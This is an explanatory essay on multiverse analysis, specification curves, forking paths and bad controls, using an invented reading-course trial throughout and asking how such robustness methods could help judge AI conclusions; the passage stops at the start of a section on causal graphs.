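# Multiverse Analysis and Robustness Checks as Models for Judging AI Conclusions

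## Conclusions that change with small analytic choices

A robustness check repeats an analysis with one choice changed, to see whether the conclusion changes too. Scientists have built several larger practices on this idea. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs all the defensible analyses of a dataset, or a sample of them, and reports all the results. In a many-analysts study, independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. Numerical analysts, who study how computers do arithmetic, calculate a condition number, the largest factor by which a problem can magnify a small relative error in its input. AI systems now analyze data, answer factual questions and give advice, and their conclusions can also change when someone alters a detail that should not matter. How much the older practices help in judging these conclusions depends on what a change of conclusion means.

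### One dataset and two outlier rules

Suppose a school randomly assigns 40 pupils to a reading course and 40 to ordinary lessons, then tests them all at the end of term. Three scores lie far from the rest, a very low one in the course group and a very low and a very high one in the other group. One analyst discards every score more than two standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). This removes all three scores, and the course group comes out 5.0 points ahead, with a p-value of 0.03. A second analyst discards only scores more than three standard deviations from the mean, which keeps every pupil and gives a lead of 4.3 points with a p-value of 0.09. Both rules are in common use, but only the first makes the result "statistically significant" by the convention that the p-value must be 0.05 or less.

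A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, assuming that the course has no effect and that everything else in the statistical model is correct. If the course did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3 out of 100 trials by the first analyst's calculation, and in about 9 by the colleague's. Neither number is the probability that the course does nothing, though people often read it that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. In *I didn’t say that! Part 2*, the statistician Gelman (2014) admitted that a magazine article Gelman had co-written on this subject gave a wrong definition in its second sentence.

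The effect size is the magnitude of the difference, here 5.0 or 4.3 points (roughly 0.5 or 0.4 standard deviations). A 95% confidence interval around each estimate contains the effect sizes that would give a p-value above 0.05 if one tested each of them, and over many valid analyses 95% of such intervals contain the true effect (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). For the reading course, the intervals run from 0.5 to 9.5 points under the stricter rule and from −0.7 to 9.3 under the looser one.

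These intervals nearly coincide, and the result flips only because one just misses zero and the other just includes it. Both analyses therefore support much the same conclusion. The course probably adds a few points, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no gain to a gain of nine, and the evidence for any effect is weak. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's position on the subject, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn that a p-value near 0.05 is by itself only weak evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, and that a relatively large p-value is not evidence for that hypothesis. Someone who believed in the course at p = 0.03 and stopped believing in it at p = 0.09 would have ignored both warnings.

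If the first analyst had tried both rules and kept the one that gave 0.03, the figure would no longer have its intended meaning, because the calculation assumes that nobody picked the analysis for its result.

The outlier rule is a fork, a point in an analysis where two or more options are defensible. Other forks include whether to adjust for the pupils' earlier scores and how to handle pupils who missed the test. A specification is one complete path through all the forks, yielding one result. Ten forks with two options each make 1,024 specifications. A choice at a fork can also change the estimand, the exact quantity an analyst sets out to estimate. If the three odd scores are marking errors, both analysts are estimating the average gain for all pupils and differ only in method. If the scores are genuine, the first analyst has instead estimated the average gain among pupils without extreme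 scores.

The claim that the course has a statistically significant effect is fragile, because at least one defensible alternative analysis overturns it. The looser claim that the gain is between zero and about nine points is stable, meaning that it holds under the variations actually tried. Trying two outlier rules is not enough to show that it is robust, which would require it to hold across the defensible alternatives, tried or not. A stable claim can also be wrong, since a badly designed reading test would distort both analysts' results equally.

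### From fragile regressions to forking paths

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that researchers fit many regressions, perhaps thousands, and publish the one or several they find pleasing. (A regression is an equation, fitted to data, that relates an outcome to several variables.) Leamer distinguished sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the dataset grows, from misspecification uncertainty, which comes from problems such as omitted variables and poor measurement. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce misspecification uncertainty, and the data contain no information about its size. Leamer's illustration is a room full of volunteers who measure the width of a coin with rulers. Adding three more rooms of volunteers would halve the calculated standard error, but finding the true width requires a better instrument, such as a micrometer. An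 ordinary confidence interval covers only sampling uncertainty. This is one reason why, as *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a book on multiverse methods, points out, the next study's estimate so often falls outside the interval.

Leamer used the death penalty as an example. A regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 implied that each additional execution deterred about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables had to be in the equation and which were doubtful, and computed the lowest and highest estimates each could reach by combining the doubtful variables in different ways.

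| Imagined researcher | Variables always kept | Change in murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 to −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 to +1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 to +12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 to +4.10 |

The right winger and the rational maximizer can report that executions deter murder however they treat the doubtful variables. The other three cannot rule out that executions cause murders. Leamer judged any inference about deterrence from these data "too fragile to be believed". He proposed that researchers report which sets of assumptions lead to which conclusions, and suspend judgment when a credible set of assumptions leads to conflicting conclusions.

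Leamer's diagnosis has held up better than his remedy. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, a reply to Leamer, objected that the extreme estimates add no information beyond a standard test for dropping variables, and that the method is arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting. The economists Angrist and Pischke later agreed with Leamer about the problem but not necessarily about the solution, according to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*. The charge of arbitrariness is serious because somebody has to decide which variables count as doubtful, and the table shows how much depends on that decision.

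Psychologists took up the problem in earnest after *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) named it "researcher degrees of freedom" and demonstrated it with an absurd result. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard a control song (p = .040). The data were real and the test was legitimate, but the difference was significant only after the team adjusted for the age of each student's father, one of eleven things they had recorded besides the birth date. Without that adjustment, the p-value was .33. The team had also left a third song out of the report and had checked the results after roughly every ten participants before deciding whether to continue.

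Simmons and colleagues also found that researchers treat outliers inconsistently. In about 30 articles from one journal, some researchers discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds and others those below 300, while cut-offs for slow responses ran from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher who hopes for significance can use any of them. To measure how much flexibility in analysis inflates false positives, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 datasets that contained no real effect. Without such flexibility, a test at the 0.05 level should find an effect in 5% of them. The rate rose to 9.5% when the analyst could choose between two related outcome measures or their average, to 7.7% when the analyst could add ten observations per group after a failed test, to 11.7% with optional controls for gender, and to 12.6% when the analyst could drop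 one of three experimental conditions. Each of these figures is for one freedom alone. With all four together, 61% of the datasets yielded a "significant" effect. Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules, under which the first analyst of the reading course would have had to report the result with the three pupils included, next to the 0.03.

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) showed that a researcher who runs and reports only one analysis can still get a misleading p-value. Write y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices, so that T(y; φ) is the resulting test. The p-value is valid if the researcher fixes φ in advance, but not if they try many values of φ and report the best result. Gelman and Loken were concerned with T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. Suppose an analyst looks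 at a chart, notices that an effect seems stronger among men than among women, and tests it only among men, at the 5% level. If there is no effect in either group, and the analyst would always have tested whichever looked stronger, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

One published study that Gelman and Loken discuss reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers insisted that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accepted this. But other choices would also have looked natural once the data were in. A pattern in pink alone or red alone would have suited the theory too. The researchers compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle, which they counted as fertile, with all other days, whereas a different team, in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25.

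This argument is about what researchers would have done with data they never saw, and no one can check it directly. Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair. They answer that a p-value also depends on data that might have occurred, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about what they would have done with different data. They add that the multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurement.

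### Same data, same code, new data

Disputes like this go more smoothly when people distinguish reproducibility, replicability and robustness. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. A result is robust if it holds when the same data are analyzed in different ways. Anyone who reruns either analyst's code on the reading scores will get the same numbers, so both results are reproducible, but the claim of significance is not robust. Testing whether it replicates would require data from new pupils.

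Some published findings fail when researchers reanalyze the original data or test the claims on new data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 74% of 504 independent reanalyses reached the original conclusion. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of 274 claims (55%) held up with new data.

Reproducibility is normally the easy part, because a computer that repeats the same steps on the same data should return the same answer. With AI systems, even this can fail because of how they produce text. A language model is a program that starts from a text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

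The program usually picks each token by a random draw, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides each token's score by the temperature and makes the token's probability proportional to the exponential of the result. If two tokens have scores that differ by 1, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring token are about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the higher-scoring token almost every time. Because the program uses the tokens it has already picked to compute the next one, one early draw can change the rest of the answer.

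An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as code execution or web search, over many steps. An AI analyst is an agent that carries out a whole data analysis by itself. A run is one execution of an AI system on a task, from prompt to final answer. An AI analyst given the same reading scores and instructions in ten separate runs may discard the three pupils in some runs and keep them in others.

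### Three kinds of AI conclusion

What counts as a small change depends on the kind of conclusion. Some AI conclusions are computed from data, like the effect of the reading course. These involve the same analytic choices that human analysts face, and a critic can inspect the code, find the choice that mattered and argue about it.

Other AI conclusions are factual or reasoned answers, such as the year of a treaty, the likely cause of a fever, or the solution to an algebra problem. These usually have a right answer, at least in principle, and involve no dataset that could be analyzed in several defensible ways. The natural test is a perturbation, a small, deliberate change to an input, wording or setting to see whether the output changes. For example, the AI should give the same year for the treaty when a user rewords the question.

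Moral and practical judgements are harder to assess because there may be no correct answer to compare the output with. People may disagree about whether to report a colleague's mistake or move an elderly parent into care. It also isn't always clear whether a change to the prompt is small. Replacing "mistake" with "negligence" changes only one word, but it may change the moral situation.

In the reading course example, the p-value crossed a threshold although the evidence hardly changed, and anyone could trace the crossing to three pupils. What does it show when an AI conclusion flips after a small change to the data handling or the wording, or when only the random draw differs? And what does it show if a hundred such changes produce no flip?

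## Multiverse analysis and specification curves

The two analysts of the reading course could end their disagreement about outliers by publishing both results. A multiverse analysis does the same for every point where analysts could reasonably choose differently. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues named the practice in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They proposed that researchers process their raw data in every reasonable way and repeat the analysis on each resulting dataset. Others have since extended the idea to the choice of statistical model, and Short, Breznau and colleagues use "multiverse analysis" as the common name for a family of methods in *Multicurious* (2026).

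### Twelve analyses of the reading course

A multiverse analysis starts by defining the estimand, the quantity to be estimated. *Visualizing vastness*, a paper on displaying large multiverses, puts this step before any modelling because results that estimate different things are hard to compare. For the reading course, the estimand is the average number of points the course adds to a pupil's score.

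The researcher then lists the forks and the defensible options at each. Short and colleagues suggest finding them through a literature review, a panel of experts, or independent analysts who each submit the analysis they would prefer. All three methods involve judgement, and a researcher who has already seen the results could quietly leave out the options that weaken them. Short and colleagues therefore recommend preregistering the list, which means putting it on record in advance.

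Suppose the school finds three forks. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

- **Outliers.** The school can drop scores more than 3, 2.5 or 2 standard deviations from the mean. The two analysts used 3 and 2. A cut-off of 2.5 drops only the very low score in the ordinary-lessons group.
- **Unanswered questions.** The school can count them as wrong, or leave them out and compute each score from the questions the pupil did answer.
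- **Covariates.** The school can compare the two groups directly, or adjust for the pupils' scores on an earlier test.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, and the school first removes any that make no sense or duplicate another. Two options can be defensible separately but not together. Short and colleagues give the example of applying an aggressive outlier rule to a small sample and then fitting a complex model. Duplicates arise when different choices lead to the same analysis. If the school also considered measuring each pupil's improvement since the earlier test, adjusting that improvement for the earlier score would give exactly the same estimate as adjusting the final score. All twelve combinations here are usable, so the school runs them and sorts the results by size.

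| Lead of course group (points) | Standard error | p-value | Drops scores beyond | Unanswered questions | Earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.95 | 0.44 | 2.5 SD | left out | adjusted |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 3 SD | left out | adjusted |
| 2.3 | 2.40 | 0.34 | 2.5 SD | left out | ignored |
| 2.6 | 1.80 | 0.15 | 2 SD | left out | adjusted |
| 2.7 | 1.95 | 0.17 | 2.5 SD | wrong | adjusted |
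| 2.9 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 3 SD | left out | ignored |
| 3.3 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 3 SD | wrong | adjusted |
| 3.4 | 2.25 | 0.14 | 2 SD | left out | ignored |
| 3.6 | 2.43 | 0.14 | 2.5 SD | wrong | ignored |
| 3.9 | 1.80 | 0.03 | 2 SD | wrong | adjusted |
| 4.3 | 2.51 | 0.09 | 3 SD | wrong | ignored |
| 5.0 | 2.26 | 0.03 | 2 SD | wrong | ignored |

The course group is ahead in all twelve specifications, with a median lead of 3.1 points, but the lead is significant in only two. The 5.0-point lead the stricter analyst originally reported is the largest of the twelve.

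### Displaying the results and tracing the spread

A specification curve plots the estimates in this table as a row of dots, from smallest on the left to largest on the right. Marks beneath each dot show the choices that produced that estimate. A reader can see at once that five of the six largest estimates come from counting unanswered questions as wrong.

The curve becomes hard to read with larger grids, because each added two-option fork doubles the number of dots. The main alternative is a density plot, a smoothed histogram of the estimates. It looks much the same with 100 specifications or 100,000, but it doesn't show the choices behind the estimates. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, propose a decision tree pruned to the most influential forks, so that readers can see which combinations of choices shift the estimates.

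Readers can also misread a density plot by treating its peak as the most probable answer. The height of the peak depends on how many similar specifications the researcher happened to include. Suppose the school added "keep every pupil" as a fourth outlier rule. In these data it has the same effect as the 3 SD rule, so the grid would grow to 16 specifications, four of them duplicates, and the share of significant results would fall from 17% to 12.5% without any new evidence. Short and colleagues call the spread across specifications "possibilistic". Each result is one that a reasonable analyst could have reached, and appearing often does not make a result more likely to be true.

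To find which forks contribute most to the spread, one can compare specifications that differ at a single fork. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) generalize this comparison in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*. They group specifications that agree on everything except the fork in question, measure the spread within each group, and summarize the results, for instance by taking the mean. The fork for unanswered questions produces six pairs, whose estimates differ by 1.35 points on average. The outlier rule produces four groups of three, with an average range of 1.2 points. Adjusting for the earlier score moves the estimate by 0.9 points.

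The ranking of the forks changes if the school cares about statistical significance. Switching the outlier rule can move the p-value across 0.05 in two of the four groups, and recoding the unanswered questions does so in two of six pairs. Adjusting for the earlier score never does, even though it shifts every estimate by nearly a point. The researcher therefore has to decide which output matters before ranking the forks.

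A more common shortcut is to fit a regression that predicts the estimates from the choices and treat its coefficients as each fork's influence. This works for the reading course, where each choice changes the estimate by roughly the same amount regardless of the others. It can fail badly when forks interact. If an outlier rule raised the estimate under one model and lowered it under another, its coefficient could be close to zero. Rewolinski and colleagues found that both these regressions and more flexible prediction models often fit real multiverses poorly, and that researchers seldom report the fit. Their own method can also use the maximum instead of the mean, which identifies forks that are harmless in most combinations but serious in a few.

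### Fertile days and feminine hurricanes

Steegen and colleagues tried their proposal on a published study of whether fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes. According to *TOP 2025*, an update to a set of guidelines on research transparency, the analytic choices included how to determine which women were fertile, whom to exclude and how to code relationship status. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* reports that the multiverses had 120 to 210 specifications, which is small by later standards. The conclusions varied substantially with these choices.

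Steegen and colleagues did not want to reduce this variation to a verdict, and they set no threshold for calling an effect robust. They did suggest averaging the p-values as one possible summary. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, which compares ways of measuring variation between analyses, criticizes that average. One problem is that two strong results in opposite directions both have tiny p-values, so their average is tiny even though the results contradict each other.

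The best-known specification curve concerns a study of hurricanes. Jung and colleagues (2014) reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and suggested that people take fewer precautions because they find such names less threatening. In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) examined the analytic choices behind this finding and identified reasonable alternatives.

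Jung and colleagues left out two storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416 deaths), after first running the regressions with both included. They explained that the death counts otherwise varied too much for their model (overdispersion). Simonsohn and colleagues note that a textbook by one of the study's authors suggests 35 methods for dealing with this problem. Jung and colleagues also used femininity ratings from nine people, though a simple male-female code would have worked. They fitted a model designed for counts, while others had used an ordinary regression on the logarithm of deaths. Although their stated hypothesis was that feminine names lead to more deaths, they tested whether femininity mattered more in storms that did more damage.

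Simonsohn and colleagues allowed two measures of femininity, two regression models, two scales for damage, six versions of the key prediction and three ways of handling the year of the storm. These make 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 144 specifications. The choices about which extreme storms to drop multiply this by twelve, to 1,728. The published curve shows only 250 of them, the 50 with the most extreme estimates and a random 200.

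The finding was not robust, because it depended on decisions such as whether to remove outliers. The multiverse analysis cast doubt on it, and critics could also use the analysis to see which decisions to examine. For example, people can debate on the merits whether Katrina belongs in the dataset. Simonsohn and colleagues did not try every reasonable alternative. Adding weaker tropical storms, which also have names, would have more than doubled the sample, but the team kept to the original list of hurricanes because most studies can't add data so easily.

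### Testing the whole curve at once

Two of the reading course's twelve specifications were significant. Whether that is more than chance would produce depends on how the specifications relate to each other. If the course had no effect and the specifications were independent tests, at least two would be significant about 12% of the time, and all twelve about once in four quadrillion trials. If the course still had no effect but the specifications always agreed, all twelve would be significant in 5% of trials.

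The real specifications lie somewhere in between. They use nearly the same pupils and the same answers, so a chance event that favors the course in one of them, such as a few strong readers landing in the course group, will favor it in most of the others, and so twelve analyses of the same 80 pupils do not contain twelve times the information of one. A standard meta-analysis assumes that the results come from separate studies. Applied to the table, it would give a lead of 3.1 points with a standard error of only 0.6, which would make weak evidence look like an effect five standard errors from zero. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) addresses pooling results that all come from one dataset.

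Simonsohn and colleagues get around the problem by shuffling. For the reading course, the test would go as follows.

1. Take the 80 pupils with their real scores and randomly reassign the labels "course" and "ordinary lessons". Any remaining difference between the groups is now due to chance.
2. Run all twelve specifications on the shuffled data. Record the median estimate and the number of significant results.
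3. Repeat this many times, say 500.
4. Count how often the shuffled data give a result at least as extreme as the real one. That proportion is the p-value for the entire curve.

Suppose, again with invented counts, that the median is at least 3.1 points from zero in either direction in 70 of the 500 shuffles, and that 50 shuffles yield two or more significant results. The p-value is then 70/500, or 0.14, for the median and 50/500, or 0.10, for the share of significant results. Neither result would be surprising if the course had no effect. The test doesn't assume that the specifications are independent, because it runs the same twelve analyses on every shuffled dataset, which preserves the overlap between them.

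The *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial* (2019) adds a third comparison, the share of estimates that have the same sign. This would be nearly useless for the reading course. All twelve estimates are positive, but the specifications overlap so much that many shuffles would also give all twelve the same sign.

*Using Multiverse Analysis to Highlight Differences in Convergent Correlation Outcomes* applied the shuffling test to the OxMET, a cognitive test given to healthy adults and stroke survivors. The researchers compared its 10 measures with 37 measures from two other tests, with and without covariates and in three groupings of participants, for a total of 2,220 analyses. They ran 500 shuffles and reported p < 0.002, the lowest bound that 500 shuffles can give, whenever no shuffled median reached the observed one.

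Shuffling suits the reading course because the school assigned pupils at random. In observational data, shuffling would also break the links between the predictor and the covariates. Researchers can instead use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data under the assumption of no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues checked the bootstrap in a simulation where five related predictors had no effect and the statistical model was wrong for the data. Each ordinary test gave false positives more than 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The joint tests gave them 5% of the time or slightly more.

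A small p-value for the curve means that chance alone is a poor explanation of the results as a whole. It does not show which specifications are right. If a flaw in the reading test favored the course group in every specification, it would lower the p-value from the shuffling test, just as a real benefit from the course would.

The median can also hide real differences. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) describes a specification curve analysis that led researchers to conclude, wrongly, that technology use had practically no association with teenagers' well-being. The association was close to zero for television but large for mobile phones, and combining several technologies made the overall figure small.

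### Extreme bounds, vibration, robustness ratios and e-values

Several related methods start from a similar grid but summarize it differently. Leamer's extreme bounds for the twelve specifications are 1.5 and 5.0 points. Leamer also allowed weighted combinations of the doubtful variables, so his bounds can lie outside the range of a simple grid. An advantage of reporting bounds is that adding specifications can't narrow the range. But a single bad specification can widen it, and the bounds don't show whether the other estimates lie near one end.

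The epidemiologist John Ioannidis used the term "vibration of effects" in 2008 for how far an effect moves when the analysis changes. Researchers in this tradition mostly vary the statistical model and pay less attention to data processing. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and describes one measure, the vibration ratio, which is the largest estimate divided by the smallest. For the reading course, the ratio is 5.0/1.5, or 3.3. It makes sense for quantities that are always positive, such as relative risks. For a difference in points, it becomes very large when the smallest estimate is near zero, and it is meaningless if the estimates have different signs.

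The sociologists Cristobal Young and Katherine Holsteen introduced the robustness ratio, which compares the average estimate with two sources of uncertainty:

robustness ratio = mean estimate / √(mean standard error² + SD of the estimates²)

The mean standard error reflects the limited number of pupils, and the standard deviation of the estimates reflects disagreement between specifications. For the reading course, the ratio is 3.1/√(2.15² + 0.95²), or about 1.3. An analyst who looked only at the largest estimate would divide 5.0 by 2.26 and get 2.2. People tend to read the robustness ratio like an ordinary test statistic, where about 2 or more counts as significant, but the specifications are not a random sample, so that threshold isn't guaranteed to hold for the ratio. A researcher could also raise the ratio by adding trivial variants with near-average results. The ratio is still used,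 and *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of early-career researchers with 16 specifications per field, describes it as the standard indicator of robustness in multiverse analysis.

All of these measures treat each specification mainly as a single number. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) represent each one by a probability distribution and measure the distances between the distributions. Two specifications with the same estimate then count as different if one estimate is much less certain than the other.

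Rognon-Vael and Rossell examine e-values as a way to test hypotheses across a multiverse. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, with an expected value of at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. If there is no effect, an e-value of 20 or more can therefore occur at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the expected value would exceed 1. The average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, however strongly the tests depend on each other. This is attractive for a multiverse because its specifications always overlap.

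The drawback of e-values is that they give only weak evidence when samples are modest. One simple rule converts a p-value p into an e-value of 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.03 becomes 2.9. Under this rule, the twelve specifications of the reading course average 1.5, far below 20. In simulations with sample sizes typical of the social sciences, Rognon-Vael and Rossell found that e-values detected slightly fewer real effects than an established correction for multiple p-values, except in large multiverses. They conclude that e-values help little if the only aim is to control false positives, and are mainly useful for combining evidence. For example, if the school repeated the trial with new pupils, it could multiply the e-values from the two trials.

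### How researchers use multiverses now

Multiverse analysis has gained official recognition but is still uncommon. *TOP 2025* includes multiverse studies among the designs that can verify published results, alongside replications and many-analysts studies. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues describe the method as marginal in the social sciences and rare in computational social science, where even one analysis can require a lot of computation. AI agents have also begun to run multiverses. In *IPMAN*, Linde and colleagues cite a systematic review by Nepomuceno and colleagues (2026), which found that 72.4% of multiverse articles contained at least one visualization, so the rest gave readers no picture of the spread of results.

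In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues reanalyzed a study which had concluded that news outlets write more about China if their country trades more with it. They varied the keywords, the minimum number of articles per outlet, the statistical model and three other choices, for a total of 144 specifications. All the estimates were positive, as in the original, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero, but the strength of the evidence varied across specifications.

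A software engineering study fared much worse. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) ran 3,072 specifications, each with four outcomes, and only six (0.2%) matched the original study on all four. In about a third, at least one original claim lost statistical significance. In another third, at least one effect reversed direction, and in the rest the software failed to fit at least one of the four models. The 0.2% may make the study look worse than it is, because a single mismatch disqualified a specification, and a model that fails to fit is not evidence against a claim. The failures are still useful to know about, because researchers who run a single analysis often change settings until the model works and seldom say so.

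Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran the largest of these multiverses, with 3.6 billion specifications, for a study in *PNAS* on how sensitive results in political science are. They counted how many estimates were significant and in which direction, and concluded that research in the field lacks robustness. They also used three machine learning methods to trace the variation to particular decisions. Most of the attention went to the count, and Modrák (2026), in *Multiverse analysis, abdication of responsibility and manufacturing of doubt*, argues that a very large multiverse should be seen as a weakness rather than an achievement. As Linde and colleagues recount in *IPMAN*, the sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the 3.6 billion specifications were poorly justified and some violated the assumptions of regression. The estimates became more stable when most of the unjustified specifications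 were removed.

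## Which alternative analyses belong in the set

Auspurg's objection to the 3.6 billion specifications was about which analyses belong in a multiverse in the first place. Treating the spread of results as a measure of uncertainty relies on an argument with three steps:

1. Every specification estimates the same quantity, the estimand.
2. Nobody has good reason to prefer one specification to another.
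3. The spread of results therefore shows how far the data leave the conclusion open.

Auspurg proposed rules that would make the first two steps true. The rules exclude inferior estimators, non-equivalent samples and outcome measures, and models that omit a confounder (a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome) or adjust for something that happened after the treatment. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, reports that only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications in one of the political science applications passed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested", and that a narrower set risks assuming away the uncertainty researchers want to explore.

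### Equivalent, unequal and uncertain choices

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, complain that researchers call their alternatives "arbitrary" or equally "reasonable" with little guidance on how to tell whether they are. They distinguish three kinds of decision. In a Type E decision, the researcher has principled grounds for treating the options as equivalent. In a Type N decision, the grounds are for treating them as nonequivalent, because they differ in precision, in how well they measure something, or in which effect they estimate. In a Type U decision, the researcher can't tell whether the options are equivalent.

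Suppose two equally careful teachers each marked every test in the reading course trial. Choosing between their marks is a Type E decision, while choosing whether to adjust for the earlier score is a Type N decision. Because the school assigned pupils at random, the adjusted and unadjusted analyses both estimate the average gain, but adjusting makes the standard errors about a fifth smaller. If the school keeps only the six adjusted specifications, the largest lead falls from 5.0 points to 3.9.

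The right treatment of unanswered questions depends on what the school wants to measure. Counting a blank as wrong partly rewards speed, while leaving it out measures accuracy on the questions the pupil did answer. If the school cares only about accuracy and many pupils ran out of time, this is a Type N decision, and the gap of 1.35 points between the two options is a difference between two outcomes. It doesn't show that the data are unclear about either one. If nobody knows why pupils left questions blank, the decision is Type U. (People who reword prompts for a language model face a similar problem, since two wordings may not ask the same question.)

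Only Type E decisions fit the three-step argument. In uncertain cases, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend an openly exploratory multiverse. They used simulated data from a fictional study of inflammation and depression to illustrate the danger of mixing the types. According to Okubo, about 99% of the specifications produced by mechanically combining the options in that example are not equivalent alternatives for the question asked.

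Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, accept these distinctions in theory but doubt they help much in practice. Classifying a decision requires knowledge of both the subject and the statistics, and Type U decisions are probably common because social scientists are often unsure what causes what.

### A bad control in half of sixteen specifications

Many multiverses vary the controls, which are the variables an analysis adjusts for. A confounder is usually a good control, because leaving it out biases the estimate. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment works. If the reading course leads pupils to read more at home and this raises their scores, adjusting for home reading removes part of the effect the school wants to measure. Adjusting for a collider, a variable that the treatment and the outcome both cause, can make a real effect disappear from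 the estimate.

Suppose several schools repeat the trial with 800 pupils, half of whom take the course. The course truly raises test scores by 4 points, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within each half. After the pupils learn their results, they rate their confidence as readers. This rating is a collider because both the test score and the course affect it. Each extra point on the test raises the rating by one point, and the course raises it by another 5 points whatever the score, because the course teachers give a lot of praise. Other influences on confidence have a standard deviation of 10 points.

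The analysts see four choices: which of the two teachers' marks to use, whether to record age in years or months, whether to round the scores, and whether to adjust for confidence. Together these make 16 specifications. The results below ignore chance and include small invented differences from the three harmless choices.

| Specifications | Estimates (points) | Mean | Significant | Robustness ratio |
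|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 without confidence | 3.8 to 4.2 | 4.0 | 8 of 8 | 5.6 |
| 8 with confidence | −0.6 to −0.4 | −0.5 | 0 of 8 | −0.9 |
| All 16 | −0.6 to 4.2 | 1.75 | 8 of 16 | 0.7 |

The −0.5 comes from simple arithmetic. Pupils in the course end up 9 points more confident, 5 from the praise and 4 from their better scores. Within each group, test scores account for half the variance in confidence, so a pupil who is one point more confident has, on average, a test score half a point higher. To compare equally confident pupils, the regression subtracts 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 points from the true lead of 4.0. In general, if the treatment adds τ to the outcome and a directly to the collider, and each point of the outcome adds b to the collider, the estimate becomes

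τ − k(a + bτ),

where k is the slope of the outcome on the collider within each group. Here τ = 4, a = 5, b = 1 and k = 0.5.

Pupils who took ordinary lessons got no extra praise, so they needed better scores to become as confident as pupils from the course. Among equally confident pupils, those from the course therefore have slightly lower scores, but this difference does not measure the effect of the course.

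The data are clear, and the finding looks fragile only because eight specifications do not estimate the effect of the course. Because of them, the estimates in the bottom row of the table change sign, half are not significant, and the robustness ratio is well below 2.

Adjusting for confidence halves the unexplained variance in the scores and cuts the standard error from 0.71 to 0.52, so the wrong specifications look like better models. Okubo describes a proposal by Slez (2019) to weight specifications by fit, which in this example would favor the wrong half. In one of Okubo's simulations, two automatic procedures selected controls from a pool that included a mediator. Both kept the mediator every time because it predicted the outcome so well. The true effect was 0.5, but their estimates were on average 0.42 too low, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value.

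Bad controls can also make a doubtful conclusion look robust. Okubo simulated a study with five possible controls, which gave 32 combinations. It was unclear whether two of the controls were confounders, and the true effect was again 0.5. All the estimates were positive, 98.7% were significant, and the robustness ratio was 2.04, just over the usual threshold. But the average estimated effect was 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 or 0.09, depending on which of the four possible accounts of those two controls was assumed, and the pooled figures did not show this.

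### Three multiverses sorted by causal graph

In the reading trial, anyone who knows when the pupils rated their confidence can see that confidence is a bad control. But in observational research, experts may disagree about whether a variable is a cause or a consequence of the treatment. When they do, Auspurg's rule against adjusting for consequences is correct but hard to apply.

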